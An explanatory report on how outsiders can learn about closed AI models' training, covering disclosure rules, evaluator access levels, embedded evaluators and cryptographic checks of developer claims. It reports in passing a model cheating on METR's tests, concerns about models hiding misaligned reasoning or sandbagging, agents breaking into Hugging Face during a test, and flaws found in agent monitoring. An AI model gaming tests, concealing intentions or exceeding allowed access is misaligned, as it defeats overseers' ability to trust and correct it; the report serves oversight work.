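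- which models the new one was built on or learned from, including internal ones, with the approximate amount of text each contributed

The experiments with random rewards, the cases of exposed reasoning and the research on teacher models all suggest that these four facts affect whether a finding carries over. Researchers would learn from them how much of an ingredient a closed model had, but not whether it mattered.

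Developers could help narrow a prediction without publishing exact figures. In the invented example with test questions, the target's predicted score after training method X is 0.5 + 0.4 × overlap, so it ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 when the overlap is unknown. If the developer confirmed that it had trained on fewer than half of the questions, the top of the range would fall to 0.7. If it also said whether the overlap was below a quarter, either answer would leave a range 0.1 wide. These ranges assume that the target matches the other model's accuracy on both seen and unseen questions. If accuracy may differ by 0.1, the first answer leaves a range of 0.4 to 0.8.

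Yes-or-no answers require precise questions. A developer that trained on slightly reworded versions of a test's problems could still deny having trained on the test. It could also answer only when the answer makes its model look good. Outsiders would learn more if a regulator or a group of researchers wrote the questions and asked every developer the same ones.

### The case against publishing more

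Developers regard how they select and clean training data as a trade secret. The briefing on Mondaq reports that they worry detailed disclosures would let competitors reconstruct a training strategy. Fast Company's *The EU's AI Act raises questions about data transparency and trade secrets* quotes the head of Photoroom, an image-editing company: "It would be a dream come true to see my competitors' datasets". *DataDecide* gives some idea of how useful this knowledge is, since a rival who knew the best data recipe would not have to train so many models to find it.

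Judge Bernal's ruling addresses only part of this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with AB 2013 without obvious harm, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would destroy its secrets. But their disclosures are so general that publishing them risked little, so they don't show that a company could safely publish its data mixture.

A better reply is that the four facts differ in commercial value. Knowing the train-test overlap would hardly help a rival, and neither would knowing that the reward process had no access to the model's reasoning. The share of code in the training data is more sensitive, but rounding it to the nearest ten per cent would protect some of its value. What earned a reward is probably the most sensitive, since the leading companies compete on reinforcement learning. Companies might tell the public only the type of reward, such as a program that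 checks answers or a model that judges them.

Disclosure also puts a company at less of a disadvantage when a rule binds every company, because it can read its rivals' summaries too. A company that publishes alone gives away its methods and gets nothing in return. Under a general rule, the leading developers would still lose more than those trying to catch up.

Disclosing some training details could also help people misuse AI. If a developer published which texts on dangerous chemistry it had removed, someone could use the list to teach an open-weight model the missing material. A list of crawled domains could help someone plant text in future training data, though the EU still requires large companies to publish it. Disclosing train-test overlap, or whether a reward process had access to the model's reasoning, poses neither risk.

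Developers might also object to the work involved. Blankvoort and colleagues reply that small teams have produced good summaries, so wealthy companies can do the same. This is convincing for the present template, but measuring overlap is harder, because the developer has to search trillions of tokens for each test and decide how similar two questions must be to count as the same. That work seems reasonable for tests that a company uses in its advertising.

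### Filing in confidence

Companies could instead give the sensitive details only to a regulator. The European documentation form already works this way, and officials who receive it must protect trade secrets. This answers the objections about rivals and misuse. A regulator that knew how two models were trained could also judge whether a safety finding about one was likely to hold for the other.

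Researchers outside the AI Office would still have to draw the same selection nodes, and they could not check the Office's reasoning. The Office may request only what its legal tasks strictly require, so it might never ask for the facts that matter to a particular experiment. A university team that studies junk text has no right to make the Office put its question to OpenAI.

The regulator could help by publishing narrow conclusions, for example that two named models share their pretraining, or that a test's questions were absent from both models' training data. An outsider who trusted the regulator could then remove the corresponding node without seeing any confidential document. However, the regulator would usually rely on what the company had written. The open letter that Uuk describes criticises the Act for resting its most demanding obligations on developers' own declarations, and calls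 on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results.

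## Giving outsiders access and checking developers' statements

Officials who read a developer's confidential filing have to trust the developer about most of its contents. A developer can instead let outsiders work directly with the model and its training records. In structured access, approved people use a closed model, or information about it, under conditions meant to prevent copying or misuse.

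### The parts of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on an analysis of 66 papers and interviews with 12 researchers to find out what access safety researchers need. It distinguishes five kinds: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and seeing information about how the company made it. A company can grant each kind without the others. It also decides how much time outsiders get and what they may publish.

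Which models researchers studied depended strongly on where they worked. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used only models built by their own organisation. Of the 18 papers by academics, 10 used only downloadable models and 5 used only models accessed through a company's interface.

Eight of the 12 interviewees said that these interfaces came with too little information about the models. Bucknall and Trager give two published examples. Wei and colleagues were measuring the effect of instruction tuning, but didn't compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference. Without that knowledge, they had no grounds for omitting the other selection nodes. Another author attributed a model's behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then heard from several credible sources that the model had not been trained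 that way.

Bucknall and Trager also want companies to offer model families, sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size or fine-tuning, but are otherwise trained the same way. The example based on Khosrowi's equation required four training runs to measure how much the share of code matters. A developer that compared several data mixtures before choosing one may already have some of the models needed, or at least small versions of them.

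Inspecting finished models can show that two of them reach the same answer by different computations, but it can't show what either would have computed after different training, so it can't replace a family of this kind.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matches each to one of the standards in the code. The last column of the table applies these levels to transport, which was not the paper's subject.

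| Level and standard | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the training data | Transport question they can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Send prompts, read the reasoning, switch off filters, use earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training | Excluded sources, dangerous topics included, areas covered by fine-tuning | Does the target behave like the source, and is the cause in the weights or the filters? |
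| AL2, state of the art | Also fine-tune it on their own data and see token probabilities | Nothing more | Does the target respond to further training as the source did? |
| AL3, more innovative | Also see and change its internal activity, and train it towards their own objective | Contents of the datasets, how the company selected and cleaned them | Does the same internal mechanism produce the behaviour, and how much of each ingredient did the target have? |

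AL1 would be enough to distinguish the two models that refuse to explain how to make a poison, because evaluators could put the same question to versions without safety training. They could also switch off the filters to see how much of the closed models' lower compliance in Bugaud's tests is due to filtering.

At AL2, evaluators could train a closed model on the same junk tweets that Xing and colleagues gave Llama and measure the damage, rather than infer it from Llama's result. But they would be adding the tweets to a finished model, so they would still have to infer the effect of junk in the pretraining data.

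In the access levels designed by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators learn the proportions of the data mixture only at AL3. The fullest disclosure they describe also includes controlled queries of the datasets, which could reveal train-test overlap. Their tables don't list what earned a reward in reinforcement learning, although their discussion of AL3 mentions "post training details". The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, and they suggest AL1 for models that pose little risk, but a researcher might need AL3 to transport a harmless finding to one of those models.

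In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires. Outside evaluators had not tried AL3's methods on a closed model either. Charnock and colleagues relied on public reports, so companies may have granted more access in private.

Evaluators also often have little time. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run prepared prompts but much too short to design a fine-tuning experiment, correct its mistakes and repeat it.

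### METR's checklist

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI before its release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. In November 2025, METR published a summary of such answers with its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model for programming. METR said that both assessments relied partly on OpenAI's statements about matters such as training pressures.

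The second evaluation relied partly on METR's earlier conclusion that models slightly more advanced than GPT-5 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by spreading and surviving without human help. METR extended this conclusion to Codex-Max because the new model's test results fitted the existing trend and METR saw no dangerous change in architecture or training incentives. METR could measure the test results itself, but it depended on OpenAI for facts about the training. The table shows some of OpenAI's statements and how someone with full access might check them.

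| OpenAI's statement | Why METR needed it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| No direct training pressure led the model to hide misaligned reasoning | METR read the reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose | Search the inputs to the reward process |
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities | METR treated the test scores as the model's real ability | Examine the later training data and fine-tune the model |
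| The measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute | METR expected no sudden jump in the ability to deceive evaluators | Compare the compute records of successive models |
| OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | METR wanted to avoid greatly underestimating the model | Interview staff and try the internal tools |

METR did not verify the statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. A company can sincerely make a statement like the first and still be wrong, as the accidental exposure of reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic showed.

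By June 2026, METR was more explicit about what this kind of evaluation can't establish. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR found this partly reassuring, because the cheating was easy to see and OpenAI had reported other incidents itself, so more serious misbehaviour would probably have come to light too. This reasoning holds only if OpenAI didn't train the model to hide its intentions. If a later model misbehaves less, evaluators won't know whether it has improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that settling this requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

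OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman then made the same promise for OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

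Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had also started work. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team has six members, who use company computers and office space. They can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

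OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, using training data, records of flagged behaviour and selected models, some of them unreleased.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, which focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
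- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training.

OpenAI provides checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with its staff "based on what each evaluation needs". This could give evaluators much more information than Charnock and colleagues found they had in January. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise because evaluators do not have the same access as employees.

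Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that evaluators should have parity with employees. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Apollo Research points out that testing only the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose long before any final version existed.

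Selection diagrams provide another argument for parity. Evaluators who have to request each document can ask only about differences they already suspect. If they have never heard of a training stage, they may omit a node that belongs in the diagram. An employee might learn of the stage from a colleague or find it in the code.

Outsiders who work inside a company may also notice what its staff have missed. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a second tester from Redwood Research, also revealed some.

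Even with the same access as company staff, evaluators would share the company's gaps in knowledge about which ingredients matter. None of the four assignments for evaluators at OpenAI includes measuring train-test overlap or comparing Astra with an open-weight model. A university researcher who wants to apply a finding from Llama to Astra still needs one of these evaluators, or the company, to investigate the relevant facts.

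### Leaks and trade secrets

Every additional person with access can leak information or have it stolen. Charnock and colleagues warn that attackers could use what evaluators learn about weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and that token probabilities can reveal parts of the architecture. Evaluators who work with several companies might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Bucknall and Trager say that even a model's size could be sensitive, because rivals may take it as a target.

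Attackers also target the evaluators. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case.

Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, and recording which files they open. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use similar precautions, as well as rooms where auditors read documents on site. These measures protect convincingly against theft of weights or large files, but they do less to stop people from remembering what they read. That is a greater concern for training methods that someone could describe in a few sentences.

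Some precautions would prevent the comparisons that transport requires. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but nobody could examine two companies' training records side by side. An evaluator could still compare models from the same company, or a closed model with a fully open one.

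METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that such comparisons are sensitive even when one organisation has information from several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about them. In its public report, METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capability or safety.

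### Who the evaluators depend on

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. However, it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for research and engineering. The same page lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The three without company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team.

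The pilot with four companies shows how this dependence can affect a report. METR let any company withdraw without public notice until that company had approved the use of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how hard it resisted these redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider very relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report.

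Accenture has a more direct financial interest. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company.

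Outside funding only partly frees evaluators from depending on the companies they evaluate. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can probably afford to lose a partner. But it would lose access to that company's systems, and the company could look for a more agreeable evaluator. A legal right of access would make evaluators more independent than donations could, because a company could no longer end an inspection by withdrawing its cooperation.

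Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, staff who fear dismissal may answer only the questions they have permission to answer, making evaluators less likely to hear about undocumented differences in training.

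### Who gets in and what they may publish

A company can admit only a few people to its offices, and at present it chooses them. Bucknall and Trager suggest tiers of access, with basic access for many researchers and sensitive information for the most trusted. They acknowledge that someone would have to decide who belongs in each tier and what counts as research. They propose that a board independent of the company's own research decide on individual projects. Such a board might be more willing than the company to approve a project that could embarrass the company. A university team without security staff or a track record could still struggle to qualify.

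Outsiders who are given access may see evidence they can't publish. Reuters reported that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish, though Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

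Published outside reviews can still omit important findings, as METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic's research shows. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

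ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable defence of withholding methods, but a weaker defence of withholding facts that nobody could use to build a better model.

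A conclusion published without its evidence can still help with transport. If METR announced that a closed model and an open-weight one had been through the same safety training, a reader who trusted METR could remove the node for that stage. But the reader could not apply the finding to a third model, or judge whether the two models' training was similar enough for a different experiment. For either purpose, they would need the evidence or a way to query the training records.

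### Checking a claim without publishing the recipe

If a developer says that fewer than half of a test's questions were in its model's training data, auditors could check this in several steps without reading the data.

Before training starts, the developer runs all the data files through a hash function, which turns each one into a short code. Changing a single letter of a file changes its code. The developer deposits the codes with a third party, so it can't later substitute other files without the auditors noticing.

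The auditors then write a program that searches the data for the test questions and reports only what share of them it finds. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal by OpenMined in which auditors develop such code on mock data before it runs remotely on the real system. The developer can read the program first to check that it reveals nothing else. Both sides must also agree on how to count reworded questions. The developer would probably limit the number of queries, since someone who could search for any text might work out which books or websites the developer had used.

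If the developer runs the program itself, the auditors still have to trust the developer to report the true result. The developer could remove most of this need for trust by running the program in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran. If the program also calculates the files' codes and includes them in its signed output, the auditors can compare them with the deposited codes. If the attestation identifies the agreed program and the codes match, the auditors know that this program produced the result from the deposited files, provided that the chip's maker is honest and nobody has broken the chip's protections.

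With a zero-knowledge proof, auditors don't have to trust the chip. The developer's computer produces a mathematical certificate along with the result, and anyone can use the certificate to verify the calculation without seeing the data. Charnock and colleagues consider both secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs promising for structured access, but think they probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. The search might cover trillions of tokens for a frontier model, and secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

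Checking the files does not prove that the developer trained the model on them, since it could have deposited the codes of a clean dataset and used another. To connect the data to the model, the developer also has to save checkpoints throughout training and record which data it used between them. The auditors load one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. They have to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

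Suppose the record divides the training into 1,000 equal stretches and the auditors repeat 20 chosen at random, using 2 per cent of the original computing power. For IBM's Granite 3 8B, whose final pretraining run cost an estimated $2 million, this would cost about $40,000. If the developer had misreported the data in a tenth of the stretches, the auditors would have about an 88 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. If it had hidden the leaked test questions in a single stretch, they would have only a 2 per cent chance of repeating it.

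This method is therefore much better at checking the proportions of a data mixture than at checking train-test overlap. A developer that claimed to have used 5 per cent code but used 50 per cent would have to falsify a large part of the record, while all of a test's questions could fit into one stretch of it. To check for overlap, auditors could combine the search with an experiment on the model, such as Wu and colleagues' check of whether it can complete the test questions. If the model completes most of them but the search found few, the data or the record is probably incomplete.

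The record also has to cover all of training. If it starts from a model the developer had already trained, everything before that point remains unproved. The auditors can rule this out by choosing the random numbers used to generate the starting weights. They then have to confirm that the last checkpoint is the model customers use. Gao and colleagues' test, which compares answers from two services, could detect many substitutions but can't prove that the models are identical.

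In the invented example, even if the overlap were fully verified, an outsider would know no more than the insider. Neither would know whether the two models are equally accurate on seen and unseen questions.

It would be easier to check a developer's claim that its reward process had no access to the model's reasoning. A program could search every stored input to the reward process and count those that contain reasoning, which could catch errors too rare to show up in a small random sample. The count would cover only the inputs the developer had kept, so auditors would also have to repeat some of the training to test whether the log was complete. METR could propose this check at OpenAI, since its work there already focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
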